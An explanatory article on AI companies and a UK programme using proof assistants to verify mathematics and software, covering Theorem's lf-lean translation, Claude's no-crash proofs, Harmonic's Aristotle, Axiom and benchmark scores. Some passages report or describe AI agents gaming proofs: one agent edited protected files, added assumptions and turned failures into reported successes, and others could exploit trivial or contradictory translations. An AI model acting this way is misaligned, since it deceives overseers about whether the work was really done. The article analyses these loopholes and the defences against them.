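# Theorem, Harmonic, Axiom and ARIA's Safeguarded AI: using AI to prove mathematics and software correct

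## Machine-checked proof and the organisations that automate it

Formal verification is the practice of proving mathematically that a program or hardware design meets a stated requirement for every input the requirement covers. Testing checks only some inputs, so it can miss faults that occur on others. Specialists have written correctness proofs for decades, but the labour was so expensive that few organisations paid for it. Since 2023, several young companies and one British public programme have set out to have AI do this work.

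Their main tool is the proof assistant, a program that checks statements and proofs written in it by people and now AI systems. Most AI companies use Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura began in 2013. Rocq (formerly called Coq), Isabelle and HOL4 are older.

### A statement, a proof and a kernel

Before anyone can prove that a function for sorting a list of numbers is correct, someone has to write a specification, which states exactly what the function must do. An obvious first attempt is "the output is in order", meaning that no number stands before a smaller one. A function that turns [3, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 3] passes, but so does a function that ignores its input and always returns an empty list, because an empty list has no two numbers that could be in the wrong order. A proof assistant would correctly accept a proof that this useless function meets the specification.

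The repair is to add that the output holds the same items as the input. Even this needs care. If "the same items" means only that every number in one list turns up somewhere in the other, a function may turn [2, 2, 1] into [1, 2] and still pass. The requirement has to count: every number must occur in the output exactly as often as in the input. In Lean the finished specification looks roughly like this:

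```
theorem sort_correct (l : List Nat) :
  Sorted (sort l) ∧ Perm (sort l) l
```

Here `l` is any list of natural numbers. `Sorted` requires the items to be in order, `Perm` (for permutation) requires them to be the same items, and the symbol between them means "and".

To prove that the function meets the specification, suppose it sorts everything after the first number, then inserts the first number into its place. Inserting a number into its place in an ordered list keeps the list in order, adds one copy of that number and leaves every other count unchanged. The function handles the empty list correctly, and each additional number requires only one more insertion, so it also handles lists of one number, two numbers and every other length correctly. This method is called proof by induction, and it can cover infinitely many cases in a page of text.

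The kernel is the small core of the proof assistant that accepts or rejects the proof. It checks that each step follows from the definitions or earlier steps by one of a fixed set of logical rules. If the programmer wrote the comparison inside the insertion function the wrong way round, the fact about order is false, and no sequence of permitted steps leads to it. In Lorica's (2026) interview, *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, de Moura explained that Lean is a big piece of software, but anyone relying on a result has to trust only the kernel. Even if the editor, autocompletion and search tools have bugs, the kernel will still reject a bad proof they help to produce.

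An AI that writes proofs is in the same position as the autocompletion. Nobody needs to trust it or understand how it found a proof, so the arrangement suits language models well. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that a model's hallucinations do not matter, because the checker rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again.

The kernel is still a program, though, and can have bugs. Kleppmann describes the checker as itself verified. De Moura counted two verified checkers for Lean in October 2026, with a third on the way. The Lean website also lists independent kernels in C++, Rust and Lean itself, and a public arena to which anyone can submit another. When two kernels disagree about a proof, one of them has a bug that might otherwise have stayed hidden. Lean FRO's *About*, a history kept by the non-profit organisation that develops Lean, records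 a further precaution from June 2026, a tool called Comparator that exports a finished proof and re-checks it in isolation.

### Theorems, programs and translations

Once a mathematical theorem has a machine-checked proof, people have comparatively little left to check. The statement is usually short and its terms come from a shared library; according to the Lean website, more than 750 contributors have formalized over 270,000 theorems. A reader must check that the statement and its underlying definitions mean what mathematicians normally mean, and can leave the rest to the kernel. In 2020 the Fields medallist Peter Scholze, who had lingering doubts about one of his own proofs, challenged the Lean community to check it. Johan Commelin led a team that did so with only minor corrections, and without fully understanding the argument.

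Proving a program correct requires a model as well as a specification. The model is a mathematical description of how the programming language or processor behaves. If the sorting function is written in the language Rust, a tool called Aeneas can translate it into Lean, and the proof is then about the translation. A compiler still turns the original Rust into machine instructions, and a chip runs them. The trusted base is everything that must be right for a checked proof to mean what it seems to mean: the specification, model, kernel, compiler and hardware. People have to decide which of these to trust without proof.

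Trusting the compiler can be expensive. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*, reports that Charles Cooper, who leads the programming language Vyper, accidentally introduced a flaw into its compiler in 2021. Vyper is a language for smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on the Ethereum blockchain. In July 2023 attackers used the flaw to drain more than $60 million from the exchange Curve and other projects. A proof about a contract's source code would not have prevented the theft if it assumed the compiler was correct.

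In autoformalization, AI translates ordinary mathematics or requirements into a proof assistant's language. At Axiom, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*, researchers supply a problem in plain language, the system translates it into Lean and develops a proof, and a separate checker verifies every step. Cooper's company Sequent does something similar for software, with rules such as "no user can withdraw more than their balance".

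In the sorting example, an AI asked to formalize "sort this list" might write down only the requirement that the output be in order. The kernel would then accept a proof of the wrong statement without an error, because it checks the proof only against the formal statement, not against what someone meant. So a person who understands the purpose has to read the translation. Kleppmann grants that subtleties may be lost at this step but calls the risk manageable. That seems fair for a famous conjecture, whose exact wording many specialists know, but it is less obvious for a bank's withdrawal rules, where many exceptions may be undocumented.

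Real specifications have the empty-list problem too. The Lean website reports that a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used C library for compressing data, into Lean and proved that, for any data up to a stated size limit, compressing and then decompressing returns the original. This theorem is useful, but a "compressor" that copied its input unchanged, paired with a "decompressor" that did the same, would also satisfy it. The converted code also passed zlib's test suite, which gives some assurance that the theorem alone does not.

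AI makes such gaps more pressing because a training process that rewards accepted proofs will reward returning an empty list as readily as actually sorting. Ramana Kumar, Sequent's other founder, studied this kind of shortcut at Google DeepMind, where AI systems satisfied a rule as written but not its purpose. In *Safeguarded AI*, the British programme's May 2026 thesis, Ammann expects that as proof search scales up, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully.

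### Why verified software was rare

Kleppmann's main example of how much work verification used to take is seL4, a verified microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system, unrelated to a proof assistant's kernel). In 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C. Proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or half a person-day and 23 lines of proof for each line of code. Jason Gross, a co-founder of the company Theorem, told VentureBeat that the verified cryptography he worked on as a doctoral student, which now protects web traffic, took fifteen person-years.

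Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people in the world know how to write such proofs. For most software, the expected cost of the bugs was also lower than the cost of proving them absent, and he adds that users, rather than the developer, often bear the cost of the bugs.

One of the better-documented cases of AI speeding up verification is an experiment by Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore, which the Lean website summarises. He verified the borrow checker of Move, another smart-contract language. A borrow checker enforces rules about which parts of a program may use or change a piece of data. Anthropic's Claude models repaired proofs and handled the routine cases, while Sergey supplied the new proof strategies. The 39,000-line proof took 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without AI. If that estimate is right, AI made the work four or five times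 faster, though for one expert who already knew what he wanted to prove.

Those were the models of early 2026. By October, the work had grown well beyond one expert and one tool. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a collaboration with Theorem, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The need for such proofs has also grown. Anthropic's researchers note that AI can now easily find and exploit the many bugs in most software, and AI also writes a great deal of code that nobody has time to review. Kleppmann would rather have the AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

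Deciding what to prove has not become easier to the same degree as writing the proof. Writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by hand, as Kleppmann says, but it still takes expertise and thought. When proofs take little work, specification makes up a larger share of the total effort.

### The organisations

The four organisations differ in age, in kind and, by a factor of about fifty, in money.

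| Organisation | Began | Leaders | Raised or committed | First target | Proof language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | Y Combinator's spring 2025 batch | Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, co-founders | $6 million | Software | Rocq and Lean |
| Harmonic | 2023 | Tudor Achim, chief executive; Vlad Tenev, executive chairman | $295 million in three rounds | Mathematics | Lean |
| Axiom | Public launch in October 2025 | Carina Hong, chief executive; Shubho Sengupta, chief technology officer | $264 million in two rounds | Mathematics | Lean |
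| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | Mid-2024 | David Dalrymple, then Nora Ammann; no director listed in December 2026 | £59 million | Critical physical systems; since 2026, cybersecurity | None prescribed |

Theorem came out of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and had four employees when it announced its seed round, which Khosla Ventures led. Harmonic's total is the sum of the rounds in its press release: $75 million in September 2024, $100 million in July 2025 and then $120 million at a valuation of $1.45 billion. KSL's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*, a Reuters report, gives the same figures for the last round and dates it to November 2025. Tenev is better known as the chief executive of the share-trading company Robinhood.

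Axiom's valuation rose faster. It was $300 million when the company emerged in October 2025 with the aim of building an "AI mathematician", according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Axiom gets $64M to develop new knowledge with advanced mathematics* (2025). Five months later, a $200 million round raised it to $1.6 billion, and by then Axiom's pitch to investors was about code, according to SiliconANGLE's *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe* (2026).

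Safeguarded AI is a grant programme of ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, so its £59 million funds other people's research and buys no shares. ARIA (2024) said it would spend the money over four years, and the programme is due to end in late 2027. Dalrymple ran it for almost three years before handing over to Ammann, as ARIA (2026) described in April. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page still listed Ammann as programme director in June. By early December it listed no programme director, though Dalrymple remained as technical adviser.

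More companies followed in 2026. According to the Lean FRO, Pramaana Labs appeared in June with $27 million from Khosla Ventures for verification in Lean. &Truth, a public benefit corporation, announced a $70 million seed round in October. TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs* names Sergey, Clark Barrett of Stanford and the investor Chris Hsu as its founders. Sequent, which checks its proofs in HOL4, raised $2.2 million in November. It will start with smart contracts, according to Tech.eu's *Anthropic backer Jaan Tallinn backs Sequent* (2026).

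Some marketing claims deserve caution. Kim (2026), in *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*, reports the company's claim that AI speeds up verification at least 100 times and that its own automation adds another 100-fold speedup. The article gives no benchmark results for either figure. AI made Sergey's Move proof four or five times faster, though with older models.

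All of these organisations use a machine to search for proofs and a checker to decide whether the proofs are valid, but they apply this method to different problems. Theorem began with software because people will have to oversee code they have not read. Harmonic and Axiom began with mathematics, where the statements are already exact and nobody has to model a processor. Both are now moving into code. Harmonic's *Announcing Our Series C Funding As We Build Momentum Towards Mathematical Superintelligence* names mathematicians and researchers as users of its system. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, including one to protect code that runs on millions of Android devices.

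A company will tend to prove what its customers pay for. As Kleppmann's remark about who is harmed by bugs suggests, the customer is often the developer, while the person who gets hurt is somebody else. Sometimes their interests coincide. Curve, which lost money to the Vyper flaw, became Sequent's first paying customer and wanted a limit on what anyone could take from its depositors. Android phone owners, however, don't commission proofs. The organisations therefore differ on what to prove first and whom to protect.

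## Theorem: proving software so that people can oversee AI that writes it

Theorem's founders argue in *lf-lean*, a research post of February 2026, that the effort of reviewing code grows in proportion to the amount of code, while the amount that AI can write grows exponentially. If that continues, software will either wait for human review or be released without it. They doubt that more testing would help, citing a study of about 100 large Java systems in which the share of code that the tests ran had no meaningful relation to the number of bugs reported after release.

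So the human effort per line has to fall as the code grows. If a person must understand each program and write a specification for it, n programs take roughly n times the effort, or O(n). Theorem wants O(1), where the effort stays the same however many programs there are. A person would review one definition of correctness for a whole class of tasks, and AI would prove each program against it. Theorem says its goal is AI that verifies programs as capably as it writes Python.

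Gross had worked on a similar idea as a doctoral student, in a verified cryptography project called Fiat Cryptography. The project's team proved a code generator correct once, and it can then produce arithmetic code for many different cryptographic curves. At Theorem the idea has become what Huge Magazine (2026) describes as "program equivalence driven development", in which an engineer writes a clean, readable reference version of a program. As the name implies, AI can then write a faster version and prove that the two behave alike. The magazine also repeats a claim that Theorem is training models to make verification 10,000 times faster, but gives no measurement for it. The speed-up Theorem has publicly tried to calculate is 350-fold.

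### Fractional proofs

Theorem's earliest published technique, fractional proof decomposition, is halfway between testing and proof. Testing is worst at finding rare bugs, because a bug that occurs on one input in a million takes about a million random tests to find. With fractional proof decomposition, which Theorem introduced in *Systematically generating tests that would have caught Anthropic's top‑K bug* in October 2025, the number of tests needed to find a bug grows with the logarithm of its rarity.

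The idea is to split the property a program should have into smaller properties, prove that together they imply the original, and then test each one on sampled inputs. Suppose a program fails only when twenty independent conditions all hold, and each holds for half of all inputs. A random input will meet all twenty about once in 2^20 tries, or once in a million. Now suppose the program's correctness can be split into twenty smaller properties, one for each condition, and that a broken one fails on half of its own inputs. Five tests of each, a hundred in all, would very probably find the bug. A bug twice as rare would need five more tests, whereas ordinary testing would need about another million. Real programs seldom split so neatly, and the reduction in testing depends on finding smaller properties that provably imply the original.

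However, the proof covers only how the parts add up. The parts themselves have only been tested, so the method makes finding a bug more likely but doesn't guarantee that there are none.

Theorem demonstrated its approach on a bug in Anthropic's software for running Claude. A language model gives every possible next word or word fragment a score, and top-K sampling keeps the K highest-scoring ones and picks among them. The bug was in Anthropic's approximate version of this step. Theorem generated tests from the high-level specification of top-K sampling, without using the code that reproduces the bug, and explained how those tests would have exposed it.

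The bug was already public when Theorem demonstrated its method, though some press accounts blur this order of events. The post's title says only that the tests "would have caught" the bug. Theorem knew which function to examine and that something was wrong with it, while an engineer checking a whole system before release knows neither. The demonstration is therefore good evidence that the method can find a rare fault in a chosen function, but weaker evidence that it would have prevented this one.

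### lf-lean and the meaning of a correct translation

With lf-lean, Theorem moved from sampled tests to full proofs. The task was to translate all 1,276 statements in *Logical Foundations*, a textbook on functional programming and formal reasoning about programs, from Rocq into Lean. (For most theorems in the book, that meant the statement alone and not its proof.) Translation suits the founders' argument because the original already fixes what the result must mean, so a program can write the specification. Theorem calls such a program a task-level specification generator. The one for this task, rocq-dove, works in five steps:

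1. rocq-dove reads the Rocq source and writes the theorem that any correct translation must satisfy.
2. An AI agent translates the source into Lean.
3. An existing tool converts the Lean version back into Rocq, because the theorem compares two Rocq objects.
4. The agent writes a Rocq proof that the original and the returned version are equivalent.
5. A grader checks that the proof is valid, that it proves the theorem from step 1, and that it adds no unsupported assumptions. If it fails, the agent revises the translation or the proof and tries again.

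The hard part was defining "equivalent". Strict equality is too strong, since Rocq treats two data types as different even when their definitions match word for word. The usual relaxation is isomorphism, which works well for data. Two types A and B are isomorphic, written A ≅ B, if there are functions from A to B and from B to A such that applying one and then the other always returns the starting value.

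It fails badly for propositions. Proof assistants treat a proposition as a type whose members are its proofs, and Lean treats all proofs of the same proposition as equal. Any two true propositions are then isomorphic, because one can map the proof of either to the proof of the other. "1 = 1" would be a valid translation of "2 = 2", and "True" would be a valid translation of "my C++ compiler is correct", if the compiler is correct. An agent could translate every theorem in the textbook as "True" and prove each translation correct.

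rocq-dove therefore requires the translation to match the structure of the original as well. If the source builds a type by applying F to A and B, the translation must apply some F' to corresponding A' and B', and the two must agree on every other pair of corresponding inputs too:

```
(C ≅ C') → (D ≅ D') → (F(C, D) ≅ F'(C', D'))
```

In the compiler example, "is correct" is true of some compilers and false of others. A statement that is true of every compiler doesn't match it for the incorrect ones, so the cheat fails. "1 = 1" fails as a translation of "2 = 2" because the number 1 does not correspond to the number 2.

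The grader also has to reject translations that fill in missing definitions inconsistently. Some sources assume facts about something without defining it, for example that the real numbers exist and have certain properties. An agent could define the real numbers in Lean as an empty type while keeping the assumption that the type has members. From that contradiction it could prove anything, including that every translation is correct. Theorem describes this check in a footnote as usually irrelevant but sometimes essential. It matters more than that for a company that wants AI to prove things without supervision, because an agent that searches long enough for a passing proof will tend to find such loopholes.

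### How much work lf-lean saved

AI agents produced verified translations of 1,237 statements, or 97%, without human help. Of the remaining 39, six were very hard and blocked the other 33. A person solved those six in about 15 hours, and the models then finished the rest.

The models needed the work divided into pieces. More than 90% of the statements depend on earlier ones, and some depend on as many as 61. No model succeeded in translating a statement together with more than nine dependencies. So Theorem gave the models the earlier translations, already verified, and asked only for the new part. The proof assistant checked that the parts fitted together. Programmers divide large systems in much the same way, which is some reason to expect the method to work on those systems too.

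Longer statements were harder, which is a reason to doubt that the results extend to ordinary software. Theorem rated difficulty by the amount of computing a statement needed, and 93% of the shortest statements were easy, but none of those that added 20 or more new lines were. Ordinary software has many functions longer than that. Theorem acknowledges that textbook problems are not real-world engineering and that the textbook was probably in the models' training data, though proving a translation correct is a different task from proving the original theorem.

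Theorem's headline figure is a 350-fold speed-up over people. To calculate it, the company surveyed large verification projects and found a median of 2,558 lines of verified code per person-year. In its post, the company says that its 215,000 lines of proof would have taken about 2.5 person-years at this rate, but the correct figure is 84. The table shows the recalculation, using a working year of 2,080 hours.

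| Lines counted | Lines per person-year | Person-years | Speed-up against 15 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 lines of Rocq source | 2,558 | 2.3 | about 325 |
| 215,000 lines of proof | 2,558 | 84 | about 11,700 |
| 215,000 lines of proof | 10,000, the rate for seL4 | 21.5 | about 3,000 |

The top row is the right one because Theorem's rate counts lines of working code and already includes the labour of writing the proofs, so it should be applied to the 6,000 source lines. The company's answer is therefore roughly correct, but its derivation is wrong. The seL4 row uses the right kind of rate, one for proof lines, but people would probably have written a shorter proof, because Theorem's models often rebuilt standard definitions they could have reused.

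The 15 hours are the weaker half of the comparison because they cover only the six statements solved by hand. They leave out building rocq-dove and the software around the AI agents, and trying out different set-ups, on a project with eleven authors. They also leave out the computing, during which the models wrote 7 million lines of Rocq. The figure of 350 might be a fair estimate of the human labour saved on a second textbook of the same difficulty, but the saving on this one must have been much smaller.

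Theorem also concludes that verified programming is catching up with unverified programming. It plots the size of the tasks AI can complete, following a method from the research organisation METR. The trend for verified code is based on four benchmarks, and the evidence that it is catching up comes mainly from lf-lean itself.

### Where constant oversight holds

For translation, the claim that human effort stays constant is largely true of the part Theorem cares about most, because nobody had to decide 1,276 times what "correct" meant. The human effort spent on proofs did not stay constant, since six statements needed a person and ten such textbooks might need a person for sixty. Better models could reduce that number to zero without changing the argument.

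The same holds for other tasks that preserve behaviour, such as making a program faster or reorganising its code. In each, the old program serves as the specification, so the new one inherits its faults. If a bank's old COBOL program rounds interest the wrong way, a verified translation will too. The bank may want that, at least until it has moved everything over, but the proof doesn't show whether the old program was right.

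A new feature has no old version to match. Theorem replies that as a codebase grows more complex, much of the work on features is transforming what already exists, so the specification for a new feature follows easily from the old ones. That is plausible for part of the work. Suppose an online shop adds a discount for returning customers. Most of the checkout should behave exactly as before, and an equivalence proof can cover that part. But nobody can work out from the old code who counts as a returning customer, or whether the discount applies to gift cards. Someone has to decide, write the decisions into the specification, and check that it matches what they meant.

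The approach in Theorem's reply therefore reduces the effort of oversight, but that effort still grows with the number of new decisions. lf-lean can't be used to measure how much effort would remain, since it contains only translation. This is the main gap in the founders' case, because an AI that builds a new product makes many such decisions, and people would most want to oversee those.

### From fuzz tests to theorems

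The study that Theorem and Anthropic published on 22 October 2026 takes its specifications from fuzz tests that programmers had already written. Fuzzing feeds a program many semi-random inputs to try to make it fail, and Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this continuously for open-source libraries. Each fuzz test has an entry point that accepts arbitrary bytes and passes them to the library. Programmers hope that no input will crash it, and the study states as a theorem that none will.

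For each entry point, the theorem is that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (an assertion is a check in the code that stops the program if a condition is false). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved this for 239 entry points in 123 libraries, that Rocq's kernel checked the proofs, and that the work took a few weeks. A fuzzer could try only a tiny fraction of these inputs, because there are more than 2 to the power of 500 million of them.

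This again fits Theorem's plan for oversight, because people had to define just once what it means for a program not to crash, and the rest came from the existing tests.

The proofs are about machine instructions for RISC-V, an open processor design, not the source code. Anyone relying on them therefore does not have to trust the compiler, which failed in the Vyper case. Developers also don't have to rewrite old libraries in a language designed for verification. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, describes this as the main advantage.

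The proofs are very long. OpenNET reports about 180 million lines of Rocq in total, and about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines of proof per instruction. The seL4 proof had 23 lines for each line of C, but one line of C usually becomes several instructions, so seL4 had far fewer lines of proof per instruction. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts Claude's output for the OpenNET project at a billion lines. That figure may include failed attempts, since the models in lf-lean also wrote many times more than Theorem kept.

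The difference between those few weeks and the 20 person-years of seL4 does not measure a speed-up, because the seL4 proof established what the microkernel does, which is much harder than showing that a program does not crash. Even so, this is far better evidence for Theorem than lf-lean is, because the libraries are real software written by other people who never planned for it to be proved.

### What the no-crash proofs leave out

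Attempting the proofs also exposed bugs, since the theorem is false for a program that crashes. According to OpenNET, Claude found hundreds that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One, in the XML library libexpat, could make a program write past the end of a buffer when given certain inputs, a common way for attackers to take over a program. Anthropic says some of the bugs had gone undetected for years.

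A no-crash theorem has the same weakness as the sorting specification that an empty list could satisfy, since a library that threw away its input and returned nothing would never crash. An AI trying to complete a proof could "fix" an image library by making it refuse some valid images, and the kernel would still accept the proof. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Claude did this, but the maintainers have to use their own tests and judgement to check that a patched library does its job.

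Bugs that cause no crash can be just as dangerous. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (Fleischer et al., 2026) describes logic bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules of how it should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A library that checks the identity of websites might accept an expired certificate and exit normally, and its theorem would still hold. The October study did find some logic errors, perhaps where a programmer had written the rule into the code as an assertion.

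The proofs also assume a simplified machine. They cover programs that run as a single thread, contain all their libraries in one file and have a fixed amount of memory, under a mathematical model of Linux. They don't cover faults from running several threads at once, from linking separate files or from real hardware. Code that no fuzz test reaches has no proof.

Most people also do not run RISC-V. Ordinary PCs and servers have x86 processors, which are much more widely used but harder to model (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). A library on such a computer is compiled separately into different instructions, so the RISC-V proof gives the computer's owner strong evidence about the source code but does not prove that the copy in use is correct. That may change soon. Eight days after the Anthropic study, the security firm Zellic and its partner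 V12 announced a proof that covers a complete x86 program running under Linux, which they believe to be the first of its kind.

Outsiders can check part of the result. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, the specifications of programs it could not prove, and previously unpublished trusted components. The failures are useful because they show the method's current limits.

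Keles is very optimistic about formal verification and counts this study among its early economic successes, but warns that people mean many different things by "formally verified" and that systems with that label can still have bugs. For these libraries, it means that 239 test programs do not crash on a modelled machine. That is much more than anyone could say a year earlier, but a customer who hears only "verified" will probably assume that more has been proved.

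Two other parts of the study were more ambitious. In one, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the zlib format. Unlike the round-trip theorem proved in Lean, this result also covers the format of the compressed data, including the header and checksum. The specification was already available because engineers had agreed on it decades ago.

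Python was harder, because its standard implementation, CPython, in practice defines much of what the language does. According to OpenNET, the researchers had AI write an interpreter for a subset of Python and a proof that the interpreter follows a formal description of CPython's behaviour. The proof could not establish that the description itself was right, so they ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs through both their interpreter and CPython. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases. The remaining programs, up to about 850, all involved edge cases that the researchers already knew about.

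## Harmonic and Axiom: mathematics first, then code

Harmonic and Axiom, unlike Theorem, began with mathematics because it is a good subject for training an AI. Mathematics has a huge supply of hard problems, and a proof assistant can check an answer without a human grader. Harmonic's technical report, *Aristotle* (2025), describes this automatic checking as a reliable and fast reward signal. The companies expect skill in mathematics to carry over to other work. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* describes the team's early hypothesis that an AI with exceptional mathematical reasoning would also do well in other quantitative fields, particularly software engineering.

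A well-known theorem also has few loopholes for an AI to exploit during training. Software specifications usually have more, which is one reason to doubt that skill at proving theorems will carry over easily to code.

### What the companies promise

Harmonic's stated goal is "mathematical superintelligence", and it is not aiming for artificial general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *AI startup tackles bottleneck where people spend more time checking AI content* (2025). When it introduced itself, Harmonic promised output "guaranteed to be correct" and models that would be "fundamentally safe" in ways that current ones are not. It named aerospace, chip design, industrial systems and healthcare as early uses. Anyone can sign up to use its system, Aristotle, through a programming interface.

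Axiom, which now sells "verified AI", uses milder safety language. Its *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) describes people posing problems and machines finding proofs, each making up for the other's weaknesses.

Nearly all of this work is about wrong answers rather than controlling AI. A system can produce valid proofs and still do things its operators have forbidden. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested three AI agents on writing and verifying programs in Lean. One of them, running the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, often edited parts of the file it had no permission to change. Sometimes it added an assumption to the theorem it was supposed to prove, and some of its edits turned failures into reported successes. The researchers solved this with an ordinary script that compared the file with the original and restored the text.

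Harmonic and Axiom can protect their theorem statements in the same way, so their promise about answers is credible. "Fundamentally safe" is a much larger claim, because a checked proof does not show what an agent does with the other files, accounts and tools it can access.

### How Aristotle finds a proof

Aristotle's core is a search program that takes Lean code with gaps and tries to fill each gap with a proof. A language model suggests the next line or few lines, and Lean runs them and produces a new set of goals to prove. The same model estimates how promising each goal is.

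A goal is proved if any one suggested step works, but a step works only if all the goals it creates are proved. The search picks the most promising step and then tries the hardest of the resulting goals first, because proving nine easy cases is useless if the tenth is impossible. The search can also try to disprove each goal, which helps it abandon false goals early.

Long proofs need a plan as well, so a second component works in ordinary language:

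1. It writes an informal proof and breaks it into lemmas, which are small intermediate results with short proofs of their own.
2. It translates the statements of the lemmas into Lean and corrects any errors that Lean reports.
3. The search program tries to prove the lemmas and then the main theorem.
4. If the theorem remains unproved, the component keeps the lemmas that worked and writes new ones, in case the plan was wrong or its steps were too big.

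The translated lemmas often contain mistakes, but these mostly waste time, since the kernel still checks the finished proof. Only the statement of the main theorem has to be translated correctly, and for the International Mathematical Olympiad people wrote those statements in Lean by hand.

A third component solves plane geometry problems outside Lean, using geometric rules and algebra. When Aristotle is stuck on a hard problem, Harmonic can retrain the model on its own attempts and let it try again. In a 2026 handout, Harmonic says its approach combines theorem proving with "recursive self-improvement". Many AI safety researchers use that phrase for AI that improves itself faster than people can follow. The retraining described in the technical report is much narrower, since it teaches the model to solve a particular problem and prove its lemmas.

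Harmonic's Aristotle solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad, equivalent to a gold medal. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also reached gold-medal level that year, with solutions in ordinary language that people had to read and mark. ByteDance's Seed-Prover reached that level with formal proofs. The main attraction of Aristotle's solutions was therefore that nobody had to check them line by line.

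### AxiomProver's exam and research papers

Axiom tested its system on the 2025 Putnam, a very hard mathematics exam for American and Canadian undergraduates, on the day it was held. The company often cites its result as 12 out of 12. According to Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, the system had solved eight problems when the exam ended and solved the other four over the following days.

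Even the score of eight is not quite comparable to a student's, because students get three hours for each set of six problems, while Axiom counted everything finished before the end of the whole exam. AxiomProver took 185 minutes on problem A2 alone. The extra days matter when people compare the result with human scores, though they hardly matter for a research tool.

AxiomProver's solution to Problem A4 surprised Axiom's mathematicians. The problem is to find how small 2,025 matrices can be if each commutes only with itself and its two neighbours in a ring. Two matrices commute if multiplying them in either order gives the same result. The mathematicians tried algebra, but AxiomProver turned each matrix into a projection onto a line in three-dimensional space. Two such projections onto different lines commute exactly when the lines are perpendicular, so AxiomProver then had to arrange 2,025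 lines in a ring, each perpendicular only to its neighbours. This version is much easier to picture, though most of the Lean proof consists of checking that the arrangement works.

Other proofs show how much work formality can add. The human and machine proofs of A5 used the same idea, which a person could explain in a couple of paragraphs, but the Lean version ran to 2,054 lines and took 518 minutes.

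Axiom moved on to research problems in 2026. Axios reported that by May five leading journals had accepted proofs from AxiomProver and more papers were under review. Mathematicians write the articles that explain the formal proofs. Acceptance shows that editors and referees thought the results worth publishing, which Lean can't check, but it doesn't show how much of each paper's value came from the mathematicians who chose the problem and explained the answer.

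### Two scores on VERINA

Both companies have tried their systems on *VERINA* (Ye et al., 2025), a benchmark of 189 small programming tasks in Lean. It can test writing the code, writing the specification and proving that the two agree, either separately or in combination, so a score means little unless we know which of these skills were tested.

Harmonic gave Aristotle the finished code and specifications and asked only for proofs. The company announced the result in *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA* (Shanker, 2025). Aristotle proved 160 of the 189 programs correct (84.7%) and found counterexamples for another 23, so it resolved 183 in total (96.8%). Counting both is fair, because refuting a false statement is the right answer, but "96.8% proof generation" could easily suggest that nearly all the programs are correct.

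A counterexample shows that the code and specification disagree, but not which is wrong. One task is to return the k most frequent numbers in a list. Its specification requires equally frequent numbers to be returned in the order they first appear in the list. For the list [4, 1, 2, 1, 4] with k = 2, only [4, 1] is acceptable. The benchmark's program returns something else, presumably [1, 4]. Most people would also consider that answer right, and Harmonic blames the specification for the disagreement.

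(The proof of this counterexample uses a Lean command that runs compiled code and trusts the result, so Lean's compiler joins the trusted base. With five numbers, readers can check it by hand.)

So about one in eight of the benchmark's statements was false, although specialists had built it to be of high quality. No system could have proved more than 166 of them. This also counts in Aristotle's favor, because it is useful for a developer to know that a program and its specification disagree, whichever one needs fixing.

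Axiom's score looks slightly better than Harmonic's, but the two scores don't show which company is ahead. traeai's *Putnam exam*, a machine-written summary of an interview with Hong, gives Axiom's score as 187 of 189 on "Verina Codegen", against 4.9% for OpenAI's older model o3. AxiomProver can't have proved 187 of the statements that Harmonic used, because at least 23 of them are false. Axiom may have used a corrected version, or counted refutations too. More likely, given the name "Codegen", AxiomProver wrote the programs itself, in which case faults in the benchmark's own programs would not matter. The very low figure for o3 suggests that the task also included proofs, because o3 could write most short functions.

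### Whether skill in mathematics carries over to software

Sosso and colleagues warn that strong results in mathematics need not carry over to programs. A proof about a program has to deal with code that runs, explicit specifications and subtle side conditions, such as what happens when a list is empty. The researchers ran one of the few direct comparisons, using VERINA and a similar benchmark, CLEVER, which Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025) designed to test the whole process from description to verified code. Here, each system received the code and specification and had to supply only the proof. The table counts successes on the entries that Sosso and colleagues considered sound.

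| System | Type | CLEVER (32) | VERINA basic (106) | VERINA advanced (77) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numina-Lean-Agent | Claude Code with extra tools | 32 | 102 | 57 |
| Claude Code | General coding agent with Lean tools | 31 | 96 | 40 |
| Aristotle | Trained for formal mathematics | 28 | 89 | 43 |
| Kimina-Prover | Trained for formal mathematics | 7 | 31 | 3 |

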